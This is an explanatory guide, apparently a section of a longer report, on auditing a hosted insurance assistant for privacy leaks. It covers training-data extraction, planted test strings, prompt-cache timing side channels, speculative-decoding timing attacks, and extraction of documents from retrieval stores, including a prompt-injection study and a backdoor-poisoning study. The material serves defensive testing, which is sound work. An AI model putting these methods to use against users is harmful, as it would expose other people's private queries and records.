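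- A weak attack failed, and the write-up calls the model safe. An AUC of 0.52 from a loss threshold is what the early language-model tests produced, and LiRA later did better on similar models. Even a failure of LiRA covers only LiRA. A limit on every possible attack takes a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy.

- Somebody with an interest in the result could write some of the training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that poisoning the training data can make membership tests unreliable, even under a looser definition that counts passages of similar meaning as members. The insurer's customers wrote its letters, so a customer who later offers a membership test as proof that the insurer used them may have had a hand in the outcome.

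## Testing how much training data can be extracted

An extraction test measures how much training text an attacker could get the model to output, while a membership test shows only whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. The insurer fine-tuned its assistant on 12,000 customer letters, so those letters are the text at risk. The insurer needs both tests because researchers have found no correlation between the passages each one exposes.

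### Memorised text and recoverable text

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as a property of its outputs. A model can hold memorised passages that nobody manages to extract. Much of what it learns is generalisation from large amounts of data rather than memorised text (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). If the assistant writes a convincing complaint about a late refund, it may have learned only the usual form of such letters.

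How much memorised text a person can recover depends on whether they already have the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of memorisation. Text is "discoverably memorised" if the model produces it when given the words that come just before it in the training data. Only someone who holds the original can test for this. Text is "extractably memorised" if an attacker without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it. The insurer can test every letter for discoverable memorisation, but its main worry is extraction by a stranger who doesn't have the letters.

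The owner's test is a fair but imperfect guide to what a stranger could extract. Nasr and colleagues ran both the owner's test and a stranger's test on GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. The stranger's test prompted the model with random snippets from Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. It recovered just over a third of the passages that the owner's test found. It also recovered 618 passages that the owner's test missed, which was 11% of everything that either test found.

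### Model inversion, the earlier form

Before language models became the main target, researchers tried to recover training data from classifiers. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues described model inversion, which uses a classifier's scores to infer its inputs. They attacked a face-recognition model in which each class was a person. Starting with only a name, they repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the score for that name, and ended with a recognisable face. They also guessed a sensitive answer missing from a survey record by checking which value best fitted the model's output.

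The first method would recover little from the insurer's classifier, because the "pay" class covers thousands of people and the reconstruction would resemble none of them. The second is more relevant, because an employer who knows everything in a claim except the diagnosis could try each possible diagnosis and see which one gives the expected score. A tester should try this on both training claims and held-back claims. If the guesses are right 40% of the time for both, the classifier has revealed a general association between treatments and diagnoses. If they are right 40% of the time for training claims but 30% for held-back claims, the extra ten points come from training on those people's records.

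### Planting test strings before training

The insurer can run a better extraction test on its assistant than any outsider, but it has to start before fine-tuning. It writes some fictional letters containing unique details and adds them to the training data. In one letter, an invented customer called Mrs Tamsin Orrell might hold policy number 482913. The insurer picks the digits at random and checks that it has never issued that number. The provider's general training text can't contain this pairing of name and number, so if the fine-tuned model shows a strong preference for those digits, that preference must come from the planted letter.

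After fine-tuning, the tester gives the model the words that lead up to the planted number and computes the probability of each of the million possible six-digit numbers. If the model has learned nothing about the planted number, its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000,000, so the chance of it ranking 12th or better by luck is 12 in a million. Testers often convert the rank to "exposure", which is log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank). For a rank of 12, that is 19.9 − 3.6 = 16.3 bits, out of a maximum of 19.9. Ranking the planted number against a random sample of 10,000 others takes less computation and is usually precise enough.

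This method can detect memorisation long before the number appears in an answer. It needs token probabilities, so the insurer would run it through the provider's API. The insurer should plant some strings in one letter each and others in four or sixteen, to see how exposure grows with repetition. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models memorised more text if they were larger or if the text appeared more often in their training data, and reproduced more of it when the prompt included more of the surrounding text. If only the strings in sixteen letters have high exposure, the customers most at risk are probably those who write often and repeat the same details.

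The real letters need a separate test because planted strings differ from them. A random number is harder to predict than most of what customers write, and an odd fictional letter may stand out in training more than a typical real one.

### Prompting with 50 tokens and comparing the next 50

The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. Some studies use other lengths. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) mention prompts of up to 500 tokens and one project that used 32 tokens for each half. Cooper describes a 50-token match, about 37 words, as the field's minimum for claiming extraction, because a shorter match could be a coincidence.

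Some tests also count near-copies. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), the technical report for Google's Gemma 3 model counts a passage as approximately memorised if it is within a 10% edit distance of the original. For a 50-token passage, this allows up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions. The insurer should report near-copies separately, because a letter reproduced with one wrong adjective still reveals its writer's illness.

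Many letters contain standard wording, such as a complaint template from a consumer website. The assistant may complete that wording without having memorised any particular letter. To find out how often this happens, the tester runs the same test on letters that arrived after fine-tuning. Suppose 90 of the 12,000 training letters match, and so do 5 of 1,000 newer ones. At that rate, about 60 of the 90 matches would occur anyway, so the tester should read all 90 and look for details that belong to one customer.

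### Why one sample misleads

Most published tests generate one continuation per passage with greedy sampling, which always picks the most probable next token. Many hosted services instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a user who repeats a prompt can get a different answer each time.

Suppose the chance that one sample reproduces a passage is *q*. The chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

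1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage in each sample, a tester who takes one sample will miss it 99 times out of 100, while a user who takes 300 will see it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Hayes and colleagues rearrange this formula to show that seeing the passage with probability *p* takes *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) samples, where *q* is the chance per sample.

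| Chance per sample | Chance of appearing in 300 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | Almost 100% | 17 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

The first row is a real case from Hayes and colleagues, who gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy sampling reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. At the following position the right token was only the second most probable, so greedy sampling picked another, and the output never returned to the original text. A greedy test would have recorded this passage as safe, but random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

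The extraction rate for a whole text can differ greatly depending on how it is measured. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports two rates for *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Greedy sampling extracted 7.24% of the tested passages, while a measure that counts passages by their probability of appearing gave 20.91%.

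Greedy sampling can also make extraction look easier than it is for ordinary users. Suppose each of 50 correct tokens is the most probable one, with a probability of 0.9. Greedy sampling reproduces all 50 on the first try, while random sampling from the same probabilities succeeds only 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about once in 194 tries. The tester should use the sampling settings of the page that customers use, and repeat the test with any other settings users can choose.

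If the interface returns token probabilities for supplied text, the tester can get *q* from one query by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, as in the earlier six-digit policy number example. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the results agreed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion language models.

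Sampling once per letter could therefore understate the insurer's risk. If each of the 12,000 letters has a 0.01% chance of appearing per sample, this test would find about one leak on average. But an attacker who knows how a particular letter starts would have a 95% chance of recovering the next part within about 30,000 samples, well under the scope's limit of 100,000 questions. Hayes and colleagues don't set a general threshold, because the tolerable risk depends on the information. They suggest comparing *n* with the number of queries an attacker can make. They add that an attacker can often check a phone or card number by other means, so one correct answer among many wrong ones may be enough.

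### Searching the answers for personal data

A 50-token match is too strict a standard for personal data, because a phone number or a diagnosis takes only a few tokens and the assistant could reveal it inside a sentence that no customer wrote. The tester should also collect answers to a wide range of questions and search them for names, addresses, policy numbers and medical details. Fixed patterns can find phone numbers and email addresses, and another language model can look for details in less regular forms. The tester then looks up each detail in the letters.

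Short details can match a letter by chance. Suppose the 12,000 letters contain 12,000 different policy numbers, out of a million possible ones. Any number the assistant makes up then has a 1.2% chance of being in a letter. If 10,000 answers contain a made-up number, about 120 will match a real one even though the assistant has leaked nothing. If a match must also include the right surname, and about one customer in a thousand has that surname, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.12. The scope's pass mark forbids answers with a personal detail "traceable to one letter", and the insurer should define this as at least two linked details that together fit only one letter.

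The other matches could still be a nuisance to customers. If the assistant makes up a phone number that happens to belong to a real policyholder, a stranger might ring it. The insurer may want to block such answers, but it shouldn't count them as evidence of memorisation.

### What researchers extracted from ChatGPT in 2023

Early extraction studies relied on slow manual checks. Carlini recalls that in a 2020 study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, researchers searched the internet for 1,800 possible examples and confirmed 600 as memorised. Nasr and colleagues automated the search by combining four large public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte dataset and indexing it for fast string searches. They counted an output as memorised only if it contained at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the dataset. They set this threshold by checking news articles written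 after the training collections, finding no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that figure.

Their main target was gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, it seemed to reveal very little training data. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to passages copied from its training data, a lower share than for a much smaller open model. The researchers then found a type of prompt that made it stop behaving like a chat assistant and produce training data about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 unique passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

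Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 outputs for personal information with methods like those above and looked up the results in their dataset. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. It concerned dozens of people and included one person's email signature with contact details. They could not confirm any personal information in about one in seven of the outputs that seemed to contain it. The 16.9% describes what the attack produced, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users came across such details. According to Carlini, almost all of the memorised text was dull boilerplate that appeared in many places online.

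The count of 10,000 reflects the budget more than the amount of training data that could be extracted. Over 93% of the memorised strings had appeared only once, and when most finds are new, many more probably remain to be found. Good–Turing estimation, in its simplest form, puts the chance that the next find will be new at roughly the number of strings seen exactly once divided by the total number of finds. If the insurer's tester gets 50 leaks and 30 of them are passages that appeared only once, the next leak has about a 60% chance of exposing something new. Nasr and colleagues warn that the method underestimates the total when there is little data.

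### What changed afterwards

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023, worked with the company to mitigate it, and waited 90 days before publishing. The prompt was specific to that OpenAI model and, as far as they knew, did not work on any other production model they had tested. Reusing it in a test today would therefore show very little about how much training data can be extracted.

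Attackers could still extract training data after that flaw was gone. An extended version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), presented two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from hosted models, including ChatGPT. These models had been aligned, meaning trained to follow instructions without causing harm. Cooper, who worked on both versions, says that his co-authors fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API for the second version. The fine-tuned model then reproduced pieces of newspaper articles from its earlier training.

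That matters to the insurer because it also fine-tuned a provider's model. Although it did so for ordinary business reasons, it can't assume that the provider's tests still apply. The assistant could reveal text from the provider's training data as well as from the letters. The insurer should run the same tests on the fine-tuned model and the original, then compare the results.

### Extracting books from four hosted models

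Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They supplied only a short opening passage from each book and asked the model to continue it. They first had to overcome refusals from two of the models. If the continuation was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, ended the story or reached a query limit.

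Over tens of thousands of words, even a very good copy contains small errors, so an exact match would be too strict. Ahmed and colleagues used a measure they call near-verbatim recall:

1. Find all runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and in the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if they are no more than ten words apart, then discard any result shorter than 100 words.
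4. Add up the matching words in what is left and divide by the length of the book.

Suppose a model reproduces runs of 60, 50 and 40 words from a 1,000-word story, with one wrong word between the first two runs and 30 between the second and third. The first two runs join into a block of 110 matching words, excluding the wrong word. The third is too far away to join and too short to count on its own. The near-verbatim recall is 110/1,000, or 11%, although the model reproduced 150 words. The measure is designed to undercount so that chance matches aren't treated as extraction.

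The best-known results are for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures aren't typical. The study covered thirteen books, and the researchers chose most of them because an earlier study had found that another model had memorised much of their text. Even so, most runs, each with one model and one book, gave a recall of 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, but extraction of one of the thirteen failed at the first step on all four models. The same happened with a novel from July 2025, which the researchers included as a control because it was too recent to be in the training data.

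A low percentage can still be a lot of text, as the 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. Ahmed and colleagues caution against ranking the models by these results, because they used different settings for each one and usually reported the run that extracted the most.

The figures for Harry Potter can't be used to predict how many customer letters the assistant would reveal, because a famous book probably appears many times in a model's training data, in whole or in quotation, while the insurer used each letter only in a short round of fine-tuning. The figures do show that a hosted model with safeguards can reproduce very long passages, and that the cost can be trivial.

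### Tests that give the model hints

Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model much more help in *RECAP*. Their system divides a book into scenes and gives the model under test a summary of each scene, the characters' names and the first sentence. The model then tries to reproduce the scene. A second language model compares the attempt with the original and writes hints about missing or wrong elements, without quoting the text, and the first model tries again, up to five times per scene. The system also has a component for overcoming refusals.

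Duarte and colleagues scored the attempts with ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that two texts share in the same order. For GPT-4.1 on copyrighted books, the average score rose from 0.38 for a single attempt to 0.47. Two different accounts of the same scene also share many common words in the same order, so a score of 0.47 does not mean that the model reproduced 47% of the text.

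The hints could supply the text that the model is meant to recall. To check for this, Duarte and colleagues included five books published after the models' training data ended. The feedback brought no clear improvement on these books, which suggests that the gain on older books came from memorized text. The ROUGE-L scores on older books still need to be compared with those on the new books, because the summary and first sentence help the model with both.

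RECAP requires the original text, so it can't show what a stranger would recover. The insurer could use the same approach to look for letters that the 50-token test missed, with newer letters as the control. This test would also resemble an attack by a relative who knows most of what a customer wrote and wants the rest.

These studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and providers have since replaced their leading models. Ahmed and colleagues noted in November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application. The results are a good reason to test current models, but they don't show how much training data can be extracted from them.

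### Leaked personal data and reproduced books

Privacy and copyright cases often cite the same extraction papers, but they need different evidence. Carlini explains that his studies test for details such as phone numbers and addresses, use prompts meant to find the worst case, and report lower bounds on how much the model memorised. One leaked medical record can be a serious privacy breach. A copyright dispute concerns expressive work, and may depend on how much of it the model reproduces, how easily, and whether the copy could replace a purchase. Cooper calls this last question market substitution and distinguishes it from memorisation and extraction.

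Courts have also disagreed about whether memorisation alone matters. According to Ahmed and colleagues, writing in January 2026, judges in two US cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works. A German court ruled that both the text memorised in a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies, but that ruling was under appeal at the time.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows how a weak measure can confuse these questions. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt and generated 100 versions of the excerpt. They counted any run of five or more words that also appeared in the book.

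Cooper argues that the headline figure is invalid. Five-word runs are often ordinary phrases, and a summary can supply the names and events that a capable model needs to rebuild a sentence. The researchers removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch words from the prompt that the model has rearranged. They also didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the measure goes without memorisation. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20–51% even though no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words from its own excerpt.

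Cooper co-wrote competing studies, including the one by Ahmed and colleagues, so he isn't a neutral judge. But anyone can check his main objections against the method, and they seem right. He accepts that some of the fine-tuned models reproduced hundreds of consecutive words, which is real extraction, but he objects to adding up fragments to claim that most of a book came out. On whether the outputs could substitute for the book in the market, he estimates that those from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. They were scattered fragments that a reader could put in order only with a copy of the book.

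The insurer's tester can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the prompt mentions a customer's knee operation and the answer does too, the assistant has only repeated the prompt. The tester should count a detail as leaked only if the prompt did not supply or imply it.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

The standard test prompts a model with the beginning of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Nasr and colleagues tried this on the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT, so they knew the model had memorised them. It produced the last 50 tokens exactly in 3.5% of cases, and came within five tokens in another 4%. A tester using only this method would have missed over 90% of these passages, even though the model could output them.

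In the same check, a related model with less chat training completed 75% of the passages. The chat model had the same text in its parameters but was much less likely to continue a passage from a prompt. If a provider offers a version of its model that simply continues text, the insurer should test it as well as the chat page.

Refusals have a similar effect. In the main runs by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter. When they restarted from the opening of each chapter, they recovered more text. An output filter could also hide memorised text from a tester without removing it from the model.

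Checks for memorized text can also miss some of it. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them online, while their 9-terabyte dataset had contained only 70. The insurer can't search the provider's training text, so its checks can miss memorized text in a similar way.

Planted strings help here because the tester knows which strings were in the training data. Suppose tests through the API show that 40 of the planted policy numbers rank first among a million candidates, but 100,000 questions through the chat page produce none of them. The chat page may be protecting the letters, or the questions may be too weak to extract what the model has memorised. The tester should try other questions until some of the planted numbers appear, then use those questions to look for real customers' details. If none appear, the report should state which questions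 the tester tried, how many times, and that the model has still memorised the 40 numbers.

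## Testing whether users can learn each other's queries or private documents

A hosted assistant also handles private text that was never in its training data. Policyholders type questions about their illnesses and upload discharge letters, and the insurer may let the assistant search a store of documents. Membership inference on training data doesn't cover this text. If one customer can find out what another has typed or filed, the fault usually lies in the software around the model, so the tests concentrate on that software.

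### How prompt caching works

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of its answer. For each token it computes a set of intermediate numbers, called keys and values, that later tokens refer back to. In nearly all chat models these numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same numbers up to the first token that differs. Prompt caching avoids computing them twice:

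1. A customer sends a prompt, and the server keeps its keys and values in memory for a while.
2. Another prompt arrives, and the server compares its opening with the stored ones.
3. If a long enough opening matches exactly, the server reuses the stored numbers and computes only the rest.
4. The answer starts sooner than it otherwise would.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) cites early tests in which caching made processing on graphics chips 1.5 to 10 times as fast, and notes that OpenAI discounts cached input for its GPT-5 models by 90%.

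If customers share a cache, a fast answer shows that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Suppose an employer has a copy of an employee's discharge letter and wants to know whether she has shown it to her insurer. The employer uploads the letter to the insurer's assistant and times how long the answer takes to start. Few other people could have the letter, so an unusually quick start suggests that the employee or her hospital recently uploaded it. This works only if the letter comes before the customer's question in the prompt, because the cache match ends at the first difference.

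### The audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this kind of sharing in September and October 2024, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker. To produce a likely cache hit, the victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. To produce a miss, they sent a new random prompt. No one else could have sent the same random letters, so any match had to come from the victim's account.

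The researchers requested only one token of output each time, so the total response time equalled the time to first token. Each test collected 250 timings of each kind in random order and cost at most $8.44. They first tested a single account, then two users in one organisation, then two unrelated accounts.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compared the two sets of timings. It looks for the cut-off time at which the shares of the two sets that fall below it differ most. Here are ten invented timings of each kind, in milliseconds:

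- Likely hits: 210, 220, 230, 240, 250, 260, 270, 400, 410, 430
- Misses: 380, 390, 405, 415, 420, 425, 440, 450, 460, 480

At a cut-off of 300, seven of the ten likely hits are faster and none of the misses are, a gap of 0.7. No other cut-off gives a larger gap. The three slow "hits" may have gone to a server that didn't hold the cached prompt. If caching made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance with probability C(20, 3)/C(20, 10) = 1,140/184,756, or about 0.6%. Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, with a correction for running several tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of about 0.27 reaches 10⁻⁸.

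They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI's affected model was an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for use in search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

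Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek had a cache, but the timings showed no significant difference. The timings alone could not have established that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, but the number of cached tokens reported in its responses did.

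An attacker also has a harder job than an auditor. The auditor can create 250 fresh pairs, but the employer has only one letter, and the employer's first upload puts it in the cache. A fast answer to a second upload would therefore not show that someone else had uploaded the letter. Because the attacker can test each guess only once, the guesses need to be good. As in membership inference, false alarms can outnumber real finds when few of the candidates are real.

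### Customers behind one shared account

Fahey found no sharing between accounts when he tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly in November and December 2025. He did find sharing when he went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many providers. By default, OpenRouter uses its own credentials, so a provider sees these customers as one organisation.

Fahey then found cache sharing between OpenRouter accounts at all three providers. Groq reported cached tokens from the first account on every test request from the second. At Fireworks, timings showed the sharing, and OpenAI reported a match on 4.8% of requests. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

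*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traced the cause to shared provider credentials. It tested five open-source gateways, none of which tied each customer to a separate credential by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer detect another's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, 12 of 28 popular models had at least one route that leaked between accounts. Another 11 gave inconclusive results, so the true number could be much higher. Because the study used one pair of accounts, it is poor evidence of how much of OpenRouter's traffic is exposed.

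The design of the insurer's assistant creates the same weakness, because every policyholder's question reaches the provider through the insurer's single account. The provider's isolation keeps other companies out of the insurer's cache but does not separate policyholders from each other. If the provider documents "per-organisation caching", testers should therefore check whether policyholders can learn each other's queries.

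### Recovering a prompt the attacker doesn't have

It is much easier for the employer to confirm a letter they already hold than to read one they have never seen. In principle, an attacker who knows the opening of a prompt can try each possible next token, keep the one that extends the match, and repeat. For eight tokens with four possibilities each, this takes at most 4 × 8 = 32 guesses. Guessing the whole sequence at once could take 4⁸ = 65,536 guesses.

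Gu and colleagues couldn't recover prompts token by token from cache timing over the network. One extra cached token saves too little time to measure reliably, a single wrong token makes all later guesses fail, and measurements are hard to repeat because each guess enters the cache. They considered an earlier simulated attack unlikely to be a real threat, partly because it needed over 200 measurements per token and a way to clear the cache between them.

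Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, reported much better results for the attacker with a different signal. Some serving software moves a waiting request forward in the queue if more of its opening is cached. Their attack, PROMPTPEEK, submits candidates for the next token together and checks which one the server answers first, so the attacker doesn't have to measure a difference of a few milliseconds.

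In tests on a 13-billion-parameter model with a shared cache, an attacker who knew the template of a prompt recovered all or part of the user's input 99% of the time on average. With a health template, the attacker needed only 60 requests to find the user's gender, age, weight and height. With no background knowledge, the attacker still succeeded 95% of the time. But the experiments simulated the other users and assumed that the attacker knew how the server scheduled requests. The attack also works only if the cached prompt stays in memory while the attacker guesses, which is less likely on a busy service. The result matters for organisations that run their own models with this software, but it is weaker evidence about large providers whose scheduling outsiders don't know.

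Sun and colleagues recovered a planted eight-word sequence without error through one commercial gateway. They used the cached-token count in each response, which was exact to a single token on that route. Their own guesses could also enter the cache, so they compared each count with one from a second conversation that the victim had never used.

The test favored the attacker, who knew about 960 words of preceding text and had only four candidates for each word. Even so, the attack took 128 requests, and the checks brought the total to 258. With 2,048 candidates per word, the researchers estimate that eight words would take 98,370 requests, and they found no stable way to recover arbitrary text. The insurer's chat page doesn't show cached-token counts, so customers attempting the attack would have to rely on timing. If the insurer opens the API to brokers, it should remove the counts from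 the responses.

### Timing an answer as it arrives

Caching mainly affects how soon an answer starts, while another shortcut, speculative decoding, affects the timing of the rest. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The service keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and continues from there. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than text the small model gets wrong.

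In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed that an attacker on the same wireless network as the user can exploit this, because encryption hides the text but not when each packet arrives. The attacker first queries the same service many times with messages on the topics of interest, trains a classifier on the timing patterns, and then uses it to label the victim's traffic by topic.

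The attacker has to choose the possible answers in advance. With two known messages, the attack identified the right one 94.7% of the time on GPT-3.5. On the ChatGPT website, where the attack also used packet sizes, it could distinguish medical from programming questions about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It identified the right language out of ten about 49% of the time. These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and the patterns can go out of date quickly. After about a month, the classifier trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

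An attacker needed much more control to recover specific details. Carlini and Nasr could recover phone and card numbers on open-source systems, but only if the attacker could make the victim's device send repeated queries with the attacker's text attached. For the insurer, the more realistic risk is that someone on a clinic's wireless network learns that a patient is asking about cancer. A tester can check for this by recording a few hundred conversations about different illnesses and seeing whether a classifier can separate them by illness.

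Prompts and responses can also leak to people who never query the model. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) found in *Penny for Your Prompts* that nine of 42 chatbot platforms sent users' exact prompts to third-party trackers. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a study that reconstructed 29% of assistants' responses from packet lengths alone.

### Getting documents out of a retrieval store

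Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The operator splits the documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the software turns it into a list in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the prompt. The language model then uses those passages to write its answer.

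Suppose the insurer puts its policy terms, customers' uploaded letters and examiners' notes into one store. A policyholder who asks, "What did the examiner decide about the knee operation in March?" may get a passage about another customer's operation, because the search itself doesn't take account of who is asking. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) adds that a customer could deliberately word a query so that it lands close to another customer's data.

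*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) separates two requirements for a successful attack. The attacker's question must make the search return a passage the attacker hasn't seen, and the model must repeat that passage closely enough to count as extraction.

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) tested whether text could be extracted from the private documents behind 25 GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that can draw on documents supplied by their builders. Assuming no knowledge of the documents, the researchers asked each GPT to suggest questions about its own field, then sent such questions with an instruction to repeat the retrieved text, a form of prompt injection. All 25 leaked stored text, 17 after one query and the other eight after two. A GPT counted as leaking if it revealed any stored text, so the result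 does not show that every document could be copied in full. In a further experiment with 100 questions designed to cover a whole book, some questions returned overlapping passages, so an attacker gets less new text per question as the attack continues.

Instructions of this kind worked less well in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024), where earlier methods failed completely or had limited success. After the researchers poisoned 5% of a small model's fine-tuning data, the model reproduced stored documents verbatim 94.1% of the time on average. For the insurer's assistant, 5% would be 600 of the 12,000 letters, which is more than one customer is likely to have written. The two studies tested different systems, so an instruction's failure on one assistant is weak evidence that it will fail on another.

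### Testing whether one document is in the store

An attacker who already has a document may only want to know whether the store contains it. This resembles membership inference, but the answer can change within minutes because the operator can add or delete a document without retraining.

*Generating Is Believing* (2024) compares the document with the text the system generates, which should be closer in meaning if the document is in the store. The attack performed strongly compared with five existing membership tests, and three common defences didn't stop it. *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a version that is easier to score. The attacker hides some words in the document, asks the system to fill them in, and counts the correct answers. If the count exceeds a set share of the hidden words, the attacker concludes that the document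 is in the store.

As in the extraction tests, the tester needs a control. If the assistant fills in 14 of 20 hidden words in a discharge letter, but also gets 12 right on similar letters that were never in the store, the score of 14 is only weak evidence that the first letter was there. The tester should use these control letters to choose the threshold and report how often their scores exceed it.

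Requests to fill in blanks are easy to spot, so a tester should also use ordinary questions. *Riddle Me This!* (2025) starts each query with a short summary that helps the search find the document, then asks a question that only the document can answer. For example, "I have a question about a knee operation at St Brannoc's in March. Which blood thinner did the surgeon stop?" would pass for a normal message from a patient.

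### The owner's check

The insurer can run a stricter test than any outsider because it controls both test accounts and can read the logs. It creates two fictional customers, A and B, and uploads 100 invented letters to A's account. Each letter contains a detail that exists nowhere else, such as an invented drug name.

The tester first uses A's account to ask about each letter. If A can't get the made-up detail, the question is too weak to test anyone else's access. The tester then asks the same questions from B's account, along with harder variations that quote parts of the letter. For each question, the tester records whether the search returned A's passage and whether the answer revealed it. If B's questions retrieve 30 of A's letters but the answers reveal none, the access control has still failed, and a reworded question might expose the text.

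The check should also cover changes over time. A might delete a letter, or withdraw a clinic's permission to see it, while a copy of its passages stays in the search index. The tester repeats the questions after each change and again after the longest delay the insurer promises for deletion.

For the prompt cache, the four-request test by Sun and colleagues gives clearer results than timing wherever the provider reports cached tokens. A sends a long random document, B sends the same document, A sends it again, and B sends a different one. Every request from the insurer's assistant begins with the same instructions, so the tester subtracts those tokens first. For a document of 2,048 tokens, the results might look like this:

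| Cached tokens beyond the shared instructions | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0, 2,048, 2,048, 0 | B reached A's cached document |
| 0, 0, 2,048, 0 | The cache worked, and B did not reach A's document |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | No usable cache formed, so the run is inconclusive |

One test that finds no sharing isn't enough, because requests may go to different servers. At the 4.8% rate Fahey found for OpenAI through OpenRouter, there is a 61% chance that ten independent trials would all miss it. It takes 61 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The insurer should then repeat the test with timings through the chat page, to see how much of the problem a customer could detect.

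### Remedies and what they cost in speed

Separate caches for each customer remove the leak between customers. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. More of the benefit is lost in services that put thousands of tokens of standard instructions before every question. Sun and colleagues modelled such a service with 5,713 requests and found that complete separation raised the cost of input to between 2.29 and 3.14 times its level with a shared cache.

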